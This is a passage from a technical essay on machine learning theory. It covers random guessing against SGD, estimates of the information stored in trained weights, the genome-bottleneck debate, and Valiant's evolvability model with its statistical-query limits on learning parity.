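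Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found a flaw in Chiang's comparison. Chiang and colleagues had started SGD from weights drawn evenly between −1 and 1, which is unusually large. Once such a network fits the training images, its loss is already very low and its gradients are tiny, so SGD practically stops. Peleg and Hein produced 2,000 networks with each method, all of which fitted the same 16 images of handwritten 0s and 7s. Their average accuracy on new images was:

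| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Guess-and-check | 82.8% |
| SGD from large starting weights | 83.6% |
| SGD from standard starting weights | 96.3% |

When 500 guessed networks that already fitted the images were trained further with SGD, their average accuracy rose from 82.5% to 95%. SGD moved from typical solutions to better ones, so it does more than find a typical solution. But the 82.5% from guess-and-check was already far above the 50% expected from coin flips, and gradient descent was not needed to reach it.

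The two groups also disagree about how network size affects generalization. Chiang and colleagues found that guessed networks generalize better as they get wider, comparing only networks with similar losses after rescaling the weights. Peleg and Hein argue that this rescaling isn't comparable across widths, and that another reasonable rescaling reverses the trend. Without grouping networks by loss, they found that widening LeNet from 269 to 43,746 parameters improved SGD's networks but left the guessed ones about the same. Adding layers made the guessed networks worse and left SGD's the same or worse, though this may not hold with more training data.

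Theorists have since proved results on both sides. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) studies a simplified network that multiplies several matrices together to reconstruct an unknown matrix. In the experiments, the unknown matrix had 25 entries and the training data fixed 15 combinations of them. A learner can fill in the rest only by favouring some kinds of matrix over others. As the network gets wider, the entries of a product of random matrices behave more and more like independent random numbers, so the 15 known combinations give no information about the rest. Guess-and-check then does no better on the rest than a single random draw that ignores the data, while gradient descent provably does well in at least one such case.

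Depth has the opposite effect. A product of many random matrices is usually close to rank one, so its rows are nearly multiples of a single row. Alexander and colleagues proved that the generalization error of guess-and-check approaches zero as depth increases, but they assumed that the unknown matrix also has rank one, so the network's built-in bias matches the answer.

Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, proved a more general result for networks with the common ReLU activation, which replaces negative values with zero. Suppose a network of width w and depth d can explain the data, and the learner picks at random among all the networks of width W and depth D that fit n training examples. Leaving out constants and logarithms, its chance of a wrong prediction is then at most about

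wdWD/n.

A small network fits inside a large one in a huge number of slightly different ways, and these good solutions take up far more space than the bad ones. If w = 10, d = 3, W = 1,000 and D = 10, the bound is 300,000/n. With 3 million examples it is about 10%, although the large network has around 9 million weights. The bound grows with W, so for a fixed number of examples it eventually exceeds 1 and guarantees nothing. This is consistent with the failure of guess-and-check in very wide matrix products. Madhow and Wang note that their learner is infeasible to run.

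### Guessing near pretrained weights

Guessing becomes practical when the network is already trained. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) added random noise to all the weights of pretrained language models and measured how often this improved their scores on particular tasks. The share of helpful perturbations rose steadily as models grew from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, and on some tasks most perturbations helped.

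They turned this into a training method called RandOpt, which scores N perturbed copies of a model on the training questions, keeps the best K, and chooses the answer to each new question by a vote among them. No copy builds on another, so a large computer can test them all at once. With 2,000 copies and 50 voters, RandOpt took 3.2 minutes on 200 processors to bring a 7-billion-parameter model to 70% accuracy on the Countdown puzzles. Across models of up to 8 billion parameters and tasks in mathematics, programming, writing and chemistry, it mostly matched or beat PPO, GRPO and ES with the same training computation.

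Much of this success came from the voting. RandOpt did much worse with only its best copy, and the other methods also improved with voting. With 50 votes per question, PPO, GRPO and ES all reached about 79% on Countdown. Formatting also contributed. When Gan and Isola applied RandOpt to a 3-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, 19.0 points of the improvement came from putting correct answers in the required format, and 12.3 came from solving problems that the original model got wrong. GRPO's gains also came partly from formatting.

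Picking the best of 5,000 copies narrows the search by only about 12 bits, so guessing can work only if pretraining has left the model within about 12 bits of a good solution. RandOpt's accuracy stayed near zero at every model size when it started from random weights. It also failed to improve a pretrained model with 0.1 billion parameters.

A small experiment by Gan and Isola shows how pretraining affects random guessing. They made 1,000 random perturbations of a network meant to continue simple curves, and looked for ones that continued a particular straight line well. Without pretraining, the perturbations hardly changed the network's predictions. After pretraining on a mixture of waves, lines and other shapes, they produced many different plausible continuations, some of which fitted the line closely. After pretraining on lines alone, the network was already nearly perfect, so guessing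 didn't help. Varied pretraining seems to put many useful behaviours within reach of a small random change.

*On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) explains the same effect by the width of the region of weights in which a behaviour appears. A random step of fixed size often lands in a wide region but almost never in a narrow one. In its experiments, 300 perturbations at each of several noise levels produced improved versions of 12 of 18 models on GSM8K. But only about a fifth of the 20 best perturbations still helped on new questions, on average, apparently because the rest had scored well by luck.

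Guessing also seems to run out of easy improvements. Gan and Isola's gains levelled off as they added more copies. In Dailey and colleagues' ES runs, all the copies usually scored worse than their parent, so keeping only the best one would usually have made no progress.

### Mistaking easy problems for hard ones, and small for large

When people report an optimizer's success without checking how well random draws would have done, they can credit the optimizer when the problem was simply easy. Schmidhuber, Hochreiter and Bengio found in 2001 that random guessing solved some benchmark problems of the time, and concluded that those benchmarks did not test difficult skills. The remedy is to run blind search from the optimizer's own setup, as in the test for active information. For a fine-tuned language model, this means randomly perturbing the same pretrained weights and allowing both methods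 the same number of votes.

Guessing can become uncompetitive as problems get larger. Suppose a random network has a 50% chance of labelling each training image correctly, independently of the others. About one network in 65,536 then fits 16 images. The searcher can reject most networks after an image or two, so finding a fit takes about 131,000 image evaluations. Peleg and Hein's SGD runs passed over the images 60 times, which amounts to 2,880 evaluations if each training pass counts as three evaluations per image. Guessing therefore takes about 45 times as much work with 16 images, and about 1.5 million times as much with 32.

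A ratio measured at one size is therefore a poor guide to the ratio at the next. Repeating the search at several sizes and plotting the logarithm of the number of draws against size will reveal exponential growth as a steadily rising line. The results on generalization have the same limitation. Guess-and-check reached 82.8% accuracy with 16 training images, but nobody can run it on the thousands of images in an ordinary training set to see whether SGD's advantage grows or shrinks.

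## Counting the bits that training writes into network weights

Estimates of the information in a trained network's weights often run into the billions of bits, but they don't measure how far training narrowed a search. Researchers count these bits in several ways, with results ranging from less than one bit per parameter to almost 40.

### Storage capacity

The most direct approach is to fill a network with data until it can hold no more. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) did this with invented biographies. A program drew each person's name, birth date, birth city, university, major and employer at random and turned them into English sentences. Because the draws are random, the information in the data is easy to calculate. The attributes and a pronoun take about 48 bits per person. The city where someone works adds no information, because the employer determines it.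 Choosing a million names from 160 million possible ones adds about 7 bits per person, so a million biographies contain about 55 million bits.

Allen-Zhu and Li trained language models of many sizes on such data and worked out how many bits each model must have stored to recall the facts as accurately as it did. The answer was consistently about 2 bits per parameter, so about 27 million parameters can hold a million biographies. Reaching this level took about 1,000 exposures to each fact. With 100 exposures, the models stored about 1 bit per parameter, and adding seven parts of junk text to each part of useful text cut that amount by a factor of 20. Rounding the trained weights to 8 bits each did not reduce storage, but rounding them to 4 bits lowered it to 0.7 bits per parameter.

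Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained models on strings of random tokens, which contain no patterns to learn. Each string had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, or 64 × 11 = 704 bits. If a string can be written in 300 bits using a trained model's predictions, the model holds the other 404. The total held across all strings rose with the amount of data and then levelled off, at about 25 million bits for a model with 6.9 million parameters. Across all the models, the limit was about 3.6 bits per parameter. Training with 32-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

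*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) combines these two results into a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter. But *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports only about 0.8 from a similar test with random labels, so the figure depends heavily on the setup.

Capacity is also the most a network can hold, which may differ from what ordinary training stores in it. When Morris and colleagues trained models on real text, the models memorized individual passages until they reached capacity. Given more text than they could memorize, they memorized less of each passage and became better at predicting new text. The count of memorized bits leaves out the general knowledge used in those predictions.

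### Description length

Another way to count the bits is to find the shortest message from which someone could reconstruct the network. Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, imagined a sender who has 50,000 images with their labels and a receiver who has only the images. With ten possible labels, sending the labels directly takes 166,000 bits. The sender could instead transmit a trained network that predicts the labels, but sending its weights at 32 bits each would take more than 428 million bits.

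*Prequential coding* transmits the labels without sending the network's weights. Both sides start with the same untrained network, and the sender transmits the first few labels directly. Both sides then train their copies on those labels, and the improved predictions let the sender encode the next batch in fewer bits. They repeat this until the receiver has all the labels and an identical trained network. Blier and Ollivier needed only 45,300 bits to send the labels this way, and the trained network classified 93.3% of new images correctly.

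That total covers the labels as well as the network. To estimate the network's share, researchers subtract the bits that the final network would need to encode the same data. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) describes the remainder as the area between the loss curve and its final level. If the loss falls steadily from 10 bits per token to 3 over the first million tokens and stays there for nine million more, the total is 33.5 million bits, and the network's estimated share is 3.5 million.

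This subtraction began as a rule of thumb, because it doesn't produce a message that anyone could decode. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) later proved that a quantity of this kind, the prequential regret, is an upper bound on the description length of the trained parameters. That length is defined relative to the distribution of parameters that the training algorithm tends to produce.

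Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, found a much shorter message that does work. A "student" network generates candidate training examples, and a "teacher" network, trained on real data, selects the ones the student learns from. The message records only these selections. Suppose both networks give two words an equal chance of coming next. Prequential coding needs 1 bit to record which word appeared, but requential coding needs almost none, because either word is acceptable. If the teacher is certain of one word and the student gives it a 50% chance, recording the selection takes about 1 bit.

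For language models whose size and training data make the best use of a fixed amount of computation, the message was about 1 bit per parameter. Qiu and colleagues also found that when two models have the same loss, the larger one can have the shorter description, whereas a count based on capacity would always give the larger model more bits.

Every such figure is an upper limit, since a better code might exist. It also leaves out what both sides share from the start, including the training program. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) cautions that these measures describe how well a particular algorithm compresses data, not what the network represents.

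### Share of weight space

Another way to count the bits is to estimate the probability p that random weights would behave like the trained network. The count is then log₂(1/p). Guess-and-check can measure p directly, but only for very easy tasks.

*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) describes a method for larger networks. The method starts from the trained weights and moves in a random direction until the predictions differ from the original ones by more than a set amount, usually 0.01 nats. Repeating this in many directions gives an estimate of the size of the surrounding region, weighted by how often random initialization would land there. For Pythia 31M, a small language model, the estimated chance of landing in that region is 1 in 10^360,000,000, which is equivalent to about 1.2 billion bits, or 39 bits per parameter.

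Writing out the weights in single precision takes 32 bits per parameter, so a description that takes 39 can't be the shortest. One reason for the high figure is that the region extends very far in a few directions, which account for most of its volume but which random sampling rarely finds. Scherlis and Belrose sample flatter directions more often to reduce this error, but they don't know how much remains. The figure also depends on the cutoff, and falls by about one bit per parameter if the predictions are allowed to differ four times as much.

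Comparisons between networks are more informative than the totals. The region shrank as training went on, and it was smaller for an image network deliberately trained to do badly on held-out images than for a normal one. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) explains that a network in a larger region has a shorter description length because its weights can be specified less precisely.

### Limits set by the training signal

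Weights can't hold more information about a task than the training signal provides. In *LoRA Without Regret* (Thinking Machines, 2025), John Schulman and colleagues used this limit to compare kinds of training. In next-token prediction, every token provides information. The total loss during the first pass through the data is an upper limit on the bits needed to memorize the data, and Thinking Machines estimates the usual loss at around 1 bit per token. A 10,000-token document therefore provides about 10,000 bits.

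In the usual kind of reinforcement learning for language models, each answer earns only one reward, and the update is

(direction that makes this answer more likely) × (how much better than average the reward was).

The direction depends only on the model and its own answer, so the second factor contains all the new information about what earns a reward. If the reward is pass or fail, this factor provides at most 1 bit per answer. It provides 0.47 bits if the model passes 10% of the time, and zero if the model never passes.

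The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained on about 5.3 million answers, and its rewards supplied at most one bit per answer, or about 0.7 megabytes in total. A reinforcement learning algorithm that also learned to predict its surroundings could get many more bits from each attempt.

The essay *bits per sample* expresses the comparison as a formula:

bits per operation = samples per operation × bits per sample.

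Reinforcement learning does badly on both factors, since it must generate a long answer to get one sample, and that sample contains little information. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) calls the method's success puzzling for this reason. As with guessing near pretrained weights, the likely explanation is that the model already has the abilities it needs, so a few bits are enough to bring them out.

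### Reinforcement learning with very few parameters

If rewards supply so little information, a small number of parameters should be enough to hold it. Thinking Machines tested this with LoRA, a method that freezes a model's weights and trains only a small addition to each weight matrix. The smallest version for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model has 3 million parameters. In reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, training only those parameters worked as well as training the whole model.

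Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues went much further in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026). Their method, TinyLoRA, adds a mixture of fixed random changes to the weight matrices, and training adjusts only the proportions. With 13 proportions, which take up 26 bytes, reinforcement learning raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 76% to 91%. Supervised fine-tuning with the same number reached only 83%. With 120 proportions, reinforcement learning reached 95% and supervised fine-tuning 84%.

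Morris and colleagues suggest that a written solution mixes useful steps with incidental wording, and that supervised training has to fit both. A reward depends only on whether the answer is right, so over many answers the useful differences add up and the incidental ones cancel out.

The table compares the amount of information the signal could supply and the amount the trained parameters could store. The last row assumes 7,500 problems, four answers to each, and three passes.

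| Training run | Most the signal can supply | Space at 16 bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens of text | about 15 trillion bits | 128 billion bits |
| LoRA with 3 million parameters, 320,000 graded answers | 320,000 bits | 48 million bits |
| TinyLoRA with 13 parameters, 90,000 graded answers | 90,000 bits | 208 bits |

Space is the tighter limit in the first and last rows, and the reward is in the middle row. In the TinyLoRA run, at least 99.7% of the bits that the rewards could have supplied did not end up in the weights.

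Some of TinyLoRA's improvement may come from answer format. For a second experiment, which trained on harder problems, the paper lists the same untrained model at 88.2% on GSM8K, and training 13 parameters raised that only to 91.8%. But the average over six mathematics tests rose from 40.3% to 50.1%, compared with 55.2% when all 7.6 billion parameters were trained. The untrained and fully trained scores come from another study, so the comparison is not exact. Llama models needed about ten times as many parameters as Qwen models, whose pretraining data may have included similar problems. Morris and colleagues think the knowledge was already in the model and training mainly changed its style, for example by making its answers longer.

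Small updates have another use. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, used them to guarantee a model's accuracy on new problems of the same kind. If an update takes C bits to describe and there are m training problems, the accuracy on new problems is very unlikely to be lower than the training accuracy by more than about

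√(C ln 2 / 2m),

leaving out smaller terms. With 456,285 training problems, a 5,000-bit update gives a margin of about 6 percentage points. A million-bit update gives a margin of 87 points, which makes the guarantee almost useless.

The formula counts only the bits in the final update, however long the search for it took. Zhu and colleagues therefore trained a large adapter first, then trained a tiny one to imitate it and rounded the tiny one's parameters to five possible values. The tiny adapter kept 84% to 97% of the large one's performance and was nearly 15,000 times as compressible. Its guaranteed accuracy was 6 to 11 points below its measured accuracy. When the tiny adapter was trained directly with rewards instead, its guaranteed accuracy was 15 points lower on average.

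### Bits per operation

Now take a model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it can store 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, according to the rule used in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026), so the total is

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³ operations.

Dividing the bits by the operations gives 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ bits per operation, or one bit for every 25 trillion operations.

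With N parameters and D tokens, the ratio is 3.6N/6ND, which simplifies to 0.6/D because the number of parameters cancels out. This makes it a poor measure of efficiency, since training on twice as much text would halve the ratio even if the extra text made the model much better.

The 28.8 billion bits are stored information, not bits of optimization, which measure how unlikely a result this good would be under a baseline. A network of the same size filled with random strings would store just as many bits but be useless for predicting text.

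Scherlis and Belrose's figure comes closer to bits of optimization, because it is the logarithm of a probability. But it counts only networks that are near the trained one and behave almost identically to it. Networks elsewhere in weight space may do as well or better, and counting them too would give fewer bits of optimization relative to random initialization.

It is a mistake to use the size of a network's memory as a measure of how well training searched. A figure in bits that depends only on the number of parameters is a sign of this mistake. If the figure would stay the same when the training data were replaced with random strings, it can't show how good the result is.

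It is also a mistake to equate the size of the file with the information in it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates that GPT-4 has about a trillion parameters and trained on about 10 trillion tokens. It arrives at 3 bits of model capacity per token, which assumes about 30 bits per parameter. At the measured 3.6 bits per parameter, the result would be 0.36 bits per token.

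### The genome as a bottleneck

Yudkowsky uses a count of this kind to argue that evolution and gradient descent produce different sorts of minds. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, each with four possible values. That is 2 bits per base pair, or 750 megabytes in total. Yudkowsky supposes that 90% of this is junk and that a tenth of the rest describes how to wire the brain. That leaves 7.5 megabytes for a brain with about 100 trillion synapses (connections between neurons), or one bit for every 1.7 million synapses.

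Everything innate has to fit in the genome's limited space, and it is added one mutation at a time. Evolution therefore tends to make small additions to existing machinery. Yudkowsky's example is sympathy. A brain that predicts other people by imagining itself in their place needs only a little more wiring to feel some of what it imagines, and this helps it do favours that others may return. Gradient descent adjusts every weight directly and has no such bottleneck, so Yudkowsky doesn't expect it to produce anything like an evolved human.

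These numbers are weak evidence. An 8-billion-parameter model's 3.6 gigabytes is 480 times the genome's 7.5 megabytes, but the model's figure is a measured capacity, while the genome's is its raw length multiplied by two guesses, one for how much of the genome matters and one for how much of that concerns the brain. If those fractions are 20% and one half, the genome's figure is 75 megabytes.

A more serious objection is that the genome and the weights play different roles. In *Natural selection vs gradient descent*, Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues that evolution mostly designed a learning algorithm that runs during an animal's lifetime. The genome then corresponds to an AI developer's training code and settings, and the trained weights correspond to an adult's synapses. Yudkowsky agrees that an adult contains far more information than the genome. On Byrnes's view, though,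 machine learning also has a bottleneck, the training code. If that code is 10,000 lines of 40 characters, it takes up 0.4 megabytes, much less than 7.5 megabytes.

The dispute is then about what the 7.5 megabytes contain. Byrnes describes another school that gives lifetime learning a smaller role. It includes Steven Pinker, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, and he places Yudkowsky closer to it. Some evidence for that school comes from a logic puzzle that people solve much more easily when it is about catching cheats, which might mean that humans have an innate cheat detector. But familiarity could also explain the result. An OpenAI language model failed the standard puzzle ten times out of ten, but solved a version about hands on hot stoves nine times out of ten. The model had no evolved cheat detector, so learning alone can produce this kind of pattern, although that doesn't prove that it does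 so in people.

If Byrnes is right, developers could in principle write the equivalent of those 7.5 megabytes into their training code, and gradient descent could then do the learning that a child does while growing up. The genome is too small for evolution to have specified each synapse separately, but training code doesn't specify each weight either, so this bottleneck doesn't distinguish brains from trained networks. A clearer difference is that the brain's learning process arose through mutation and selection, while engineers designed the one that trains networks.

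## Testing what selection can learn: Valiant's evolvability model

The size of a genome limits how much evolution can store in it, but mutation and selection may also be unable to find a mechanism that would fit. In *Evolvability*, the computer scientist Valiant (2009) asked which mechanisms they can find with a realistic population size and number of generations. He treats evolution as a restricted form of learning, so it can be compared with gradient descent in the same terms.

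### The parts of the model

Suppose a cell either makes a certain protein or doesn't, depending on which of n other proteins are present. An *ideal function*, f, gives the best response to every combination x of those proteins, with +1 for "make it" and −1 for "don't". The genome contains a *representation*, r, which determines the cell's actual response. The *performance* of r is the average of f(x) × r(x) over the conditions the organism meets. This is the share of right responses minus the share of wrong ones, so flipping a coin scores 0 on average and being right 75% of the time scores 0.5.

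In each generation, an efficient random procedure generates mutated versions of r. Populations are limited, so the number of versions may grow no faster than a polynomial in n, such as n². A random sample of conditions then gives an estimate of each version's performance.

Selection compares these estimates with the estimate for r, using a tolerance t. A mutation is beneficial if it raises performance by at least t, harmful if it lowers performance by more than t, and neutral otherwise. If any mutations are beneficial, one of them becomes the next r. Otherwise, a neutral one does, and r itself counts as neutral.

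Valiant calls a class of ideal functions evolvable under a given distribution of conditions if a single mutation procedure works for every function in the class. From any starting representation, the procedure must reach a performance above 1 − ε with probability above 1 − ε. The numbers of generations, mutations and sampled conditions must all be at most polynomial in n and 1/ε. The tolerance also cannot be too small, because a population of limited size could not detect such small differences in performance.

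### Evolving a simple rule

A *monotone conjunction* is a rule such as "make the protein only if A and B are both present", with any number of conditions joined by "and" and none preceded by "not". Valiant proved that these rules are evolvable when all combinations of conditions are equally likely. In his proof, mutations add a condition, remove one, or swap one for another.

Suppose there are four proteins, A to D, and the ideal rule is "A and B". The table gives the performance of some possible rules.

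| Rule | Performance |
|---|---|
| C | 0 |
| C and D | 0.25 |
| A and C | 0.5 |
| A, C and D | 0.5 |
| A, B, C and D | 0.625 |
| A, B and C | 0.75 |
| A and B | 1 |

Evolution starts from "C and D", with a tolerance of 0.1 and accurate estimates. Six of the eight possible mutations bring in A or B and raise performance to 0.5. The other two remove C or D and lower it to 0, so selection picks one of the six. If the new rule is "A and C", adding B raises performance to 0.75, and swapping C for B raises it to 1. Once the rule contains both A and B, losing either is harmful, and the only beneficial mutations remove C or D. Evolution therefore reaches the ideal rule in two to four generations.

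With more proteins, the ideal rule may have many conditions. Such a rule is almost never satisfied, so a short rule that is rarely satisfied is close enough. Valiant therefore limits rules to about log₂(n/ε) conditions. Every useful mutation then improves performance by at least about (ε/n)², and evolution takes about n log(n/ε) generations.

To detect such small improvements reliably, the proof uses about (n/ε)⁶ sampled conditions per mutation. Ignoring constants, that is 10¹⁸ for n = 100 and ε = 0.1. A smaller sample might be enough in practice, but a polynomial bound doesn't guarantee that the required population size is realistic.

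### Selection as a series of queries

A *statistical query* is a request for an approximate average over the data. A learner limited to such queries never sees an individual example. It might ask how often the right decision is "yes" when A is present, and get an answer accurate to within a tolerance τ. In a *correlational* statistical query, which is more limited, the learner chooses a function g and gets the approximate average of f(x) × g(x), which is the performance of g.

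Vitaly Feldman proved in 2008 that a class is evolvable exactly when a learner can learn it efficiently from correlational statistical queries. A learner can imitate evolution with these queries by generating the mutations itself, querying the performance of each one, and applying the selection rule.

The other direction requires a mutation procedure that can use selection to answer a learner's queries, and Feldman's *Robustness of Evolvability* describes one. Suppose the learner needs to test whether the performance of g is at least 0.2, and the tolerance of selection is 0.01. The procedure produces a mutation that follows g in 5% of cases where the organism would otherwise flip a coin. This adds 0.05 times the performance of g, which reaches 0.01 only if the performance of g is at least 0.2. If the mutation spreads, g has passed the test, and the new genome records the result. A series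 of such comparisons can narrow down the performance of g. Once the genome holds enough results, the procedure computes the learner's final rule and produces it as a mutation.

Feldman also showed that many details of the model do not affect which classes are evolvable. The tolerance can stay fixed, and selection can choose among the best mutations instead of among all the beneficial ones. Selection for better mutations can also be weak, provided that evolution starts from a particular representation.

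What does matter is how fitness is defined. Suppose a representation can hedge by giving a value h between −1 and 1, and fitness depends on the squared error. Since f² is always 1, the average squared error is

1 − 2 × average of (f × h) + average of h².

The last term doesn't involve f, so scores can also reveal how often different conditions occur. With this measure, or any other that isn't essentially linear, the evolvable classes are all those learnable from general statistical queries.

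The extra information makes no difference if the procedure is designed for one known distribution of conditions, but it helps when a single procedure has to work for every distribution. With the original measure, Feldman found such a procedure for *singletons*, functions that return yes for exactly one combination of conditions. Some classes that general statistical queries can learn have no such procedure with that measure.

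### Why parity is out of reach

A *parity function* outputs yes if an odd number of the proteins in some set S are present. With n proteins there are 2ⁿ possible sets. When all combinations of conditions are equally likely, any two different parity functions agree exactly half the time. So if S contains 50 proteins, a parity function that includes 49 of them has a performance of 0, the same as one that includes none of them, and selection cannot favor the closer one.

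Other kinds of representation don't help, because no function can correlate well with many parities at once. The squares of its correlations with all 2ⁿ parities add up to at most 1, so fewer than 1/τ² of them can exceed τ in size. If τ is 0.01, an answer of 0 rules out fewer than 10,000 parities. *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (2026) gives the general bound for d functions that are uncorrelated with each other, which is at least

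(d − 1) × τ²

queries. For 100 proteins, d is 2¹⁰⁰, and the bound is about 10²⁶ queries.

A learner that sees individual examples can solve the same problem easily. Each example with its right answer gives one equation about which proteins belong to S, just as each score in the guessing game gives one equation. Slightly more than 100 random examples are therefore usually enough.

Parity is hard for selection because there are so many possible sets S. If S is known to contain exactly three of the 100 proteins, there are only 161,700 possible sets, and evolution could test them one by one.

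### Gradient descent on the same scale

Since mutation and selection can follow the gradient on average, it is natural to ask whether gradient descent could learn parities. Consider a network with output h, trained to minimize half the squared error. The slope of the loss for one weight is

average of (h × h′) − average of (f × h′),

where h′ is the rate at which the output changes with that weight. Only the second average depends on the right answers, and it is a correlation of the kind that a correlational query returns. *SGD learning on neural networks* (2023) therefore gives gradient descent with averaged, slightly noisy gradients as an example of a correlational-query algorithm. If h′ stays between −1 and 1 and the target is a parity over 100 variables, this second average is typically no more than about 10⁻¹⁵. The gradient is then almost the same whichever parity is correct, and a little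 noise hides the difference.

Abbe and Sandon (2020) proved in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* that gradient descent on the full data can't learn parities efficiently if its gradients contain a modest amount of noise. They also proved that stochastic gradient descent with one example per step can imitate any efficient learning algorithm, including one that solves for a parity.

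Abbe, Kamath and colleagues (2021) found in *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* that what gradient descent can learn depends on the batch size, b, and the precision, ρ, which is the rounding step for slopes between −1 and 1. If bρ is below 1/8, gradient descent can imitate any learner that works from examples. A batch of 1,000 meets this condition with 13 bits of precision. If ρ is larger than roughly √(log n / b), gradient descent can do no more than a statistical-query learner. What it can do between the two limits is unknown.

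Enough precision can let the network recover single examples from an average. In a batch of four, the share of examples with A present must be 0, ¼, ½, ¾ or 1, so an answer that is off by less than 1/8 gives the exact count. The procedure then looks for longer and longer patterns in new batches until just one example in a batch fits. The other slopes computed from the same batch give the rest of that example.

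This depends on getting many numbers from the same examples. According to Abbe and colleagues, a learner that gets only one yes-or-no answer per batch of examples can't simulate every learner, even if the answers are exact. Selection in Valiant's model is similarly limited, because each mutation gets a single score from its own sample of conditions. More precise fitness scores would therefore probably not make evolution as powerful as learning from precise gradients.

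*On the hardness of learning under symmetries* (2024) states that a problem that is hard for statistical queries is hard for any gradient-based algorithm. This claim is too broad, because it holds only when the gradients are imprecise enough given their batch size. *Learning sum of diverse features* (2024) is more careful. It notes that the noise in real stochastic gradient descent has a different structure from the error in a query, and it uses the query bounds as a baseline.

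The positive results are also weak evidence about ordinary training. The network that imitates any learner has to start from specially chosen weights that contain the learning algorithm it imitates. Abbe and colleagues don't think modern deep learning works this way. If standard assumptions in cryptography hold, no single fixed network can learn everything that is efficiently learnable. Abbe and Sandon conjecture that gradient descent from random starting weights fails on functions like parity, even when it trains on one example at a time with no added noise.

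Feldman's mutation procedures have the same limitation because they also contain a learning algorithm that somebody had to supply, so much of the success in both cases is due to the setup.

### Recombination and changing targets

Varun Kanade added recombination to the model in 2011. In some cases, recombination reduces the number of generations exponentially, but it requires a larger population. Performance is still the only feedback, so recombination doesn't make parities evolvable.

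Evolution in the model can also follow an ideal function that changes over time. After a sudden change, the current representation becomes a new starting point, which is one reason Valiant requires evolution to succeed from any start. For slow, continual change, every evolution procedure in the model can be converted into one that tolerates some drift. Under a restricted distribution of conditions, one procedure for evolving linear rules, which compare a weighted sum with a threshold, tolerates a drift rate proportional to ε/n. For ε = 0.1 and n = 100, the rate is on the order of 0.001 per generation.

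A changing target can even make evolution easier. Valiant suggests that complex mechanisms evolve in stages, each with its own evolvable ideal, and that the products of one stage become inputs to the next. Suppose the environment first rewards the parity of one protein in S, then of two, and so on up to 50. At each stage, evolution only has to find the next protein, so it needs at most 5,000 tests in total. The environment would have to supply all 50 rewards in a suitable order, much as the experimenters in Avida rewarded simpler operations. If evolution works in stages, living things should consist of many small modules, and Valiant offers this as an explanation of modularity in biology.

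### How far the model applies to biology

One objection is that the model leaves out most of population genetics. Only one representation survives each generation, whereas a real population contains many variants that compete and interbreed. Valiant replies that the representation can stand for the whole population's genes, with one member's genes controlling behaviour and the others held in reserve. Recombination then splices parts of this long genome together. The model can therefore describe a varied population, but this doesn't show that real populations evolve as efficiently as the proofs require. Valiant leaves open whether biological evolution has abilities that the model lacks, but conjectures that any such abilities are within reach of an efficient learner working from examples.

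Another objection is that the positive results depend on mutation procedures designed to produce them. A mutation procedure can be any efficient program, even one that doesn't resemble biology. Nock and Nielsen (2017), in *Evolving a Vector Space with any Generating Set*, criticize constructions that record answers in the genome. In these constructions, the genome keeps growing, producing each mutation can take as much work as running an optimizer, and in some versions the process occasionally erases its whole history and restarts.

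Some later results use simpler procedures. Nock and Nielsen evolve weighted combinations of fixed functions with a fixed set of mutations that each shift the weights. Their method works for any distribution of conditions, never restarts, and takes a number of steps roughly proportional to 1/ε². Diochnos's *On the Evolution of Monotone Conjunctions* extends Valiant's procedure of adding, removing and swapping conditions to cases where conditions are not equally likely to be present or absent. Diochnos's *On the Evolvability of Monotone Conjunctions with an Evolutionary Mutation Mechanism* (2021) replaces that procedure with the random mutation of a standard evolutionary algorithm. Conjunctions still evolve if every condition has the same probability of being present, either one half or at most one third. These results answer the objection for some simple classes, but not for everything that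 Feldman's theorem covers.

Because the model allows any efficient mutation procedure, its positive results are weaker and its negative results are stronger. If no efficient procedure can evolve parities, then realistic mutations can't either, as long as selection responds only to average performance and the ideal function stays fixed.

### Misreading a result about a class

Valiant's theory applies to classes of functions, so using it to declare that a single trait can or can't evolve is a mistake. Any one parity function is easy to evolve with a mutation procedure that happens to propose it, but the theorem rules out a single procedure that works for all 2ⁿ of them. A claim that "the eye is not evolvable", with no mention of a class of functions or a distribution of conditions, is a sign of this mistake.

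A simulation at one small size can also mislead. Fidalgo and Ye (2025), in *Simulating Evolvability as a Learning Algorithm*, found that parity functions of five variables could evolve, but that evolution failed with 10 or more. Five variables allow only 32 parities, so a search can find the right one by luck. The same simulations evolved monotone conjunctions of up to 50 variables in about one generation. This may also be less impressive than it looks, because a conjunction of 25 variables is true for only about one input in 33 million, so almost any other long conjunction agrees with it on nearly every input. Comparing starting and final performance would show how much selection contributed.

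## Testing whether selection can reach a peak in feasible time

Valiant's model allows any efficient mutation procedure. A narrower question is how long a population takes to reach a local optimum through ordinary mutations, tried one at a time.

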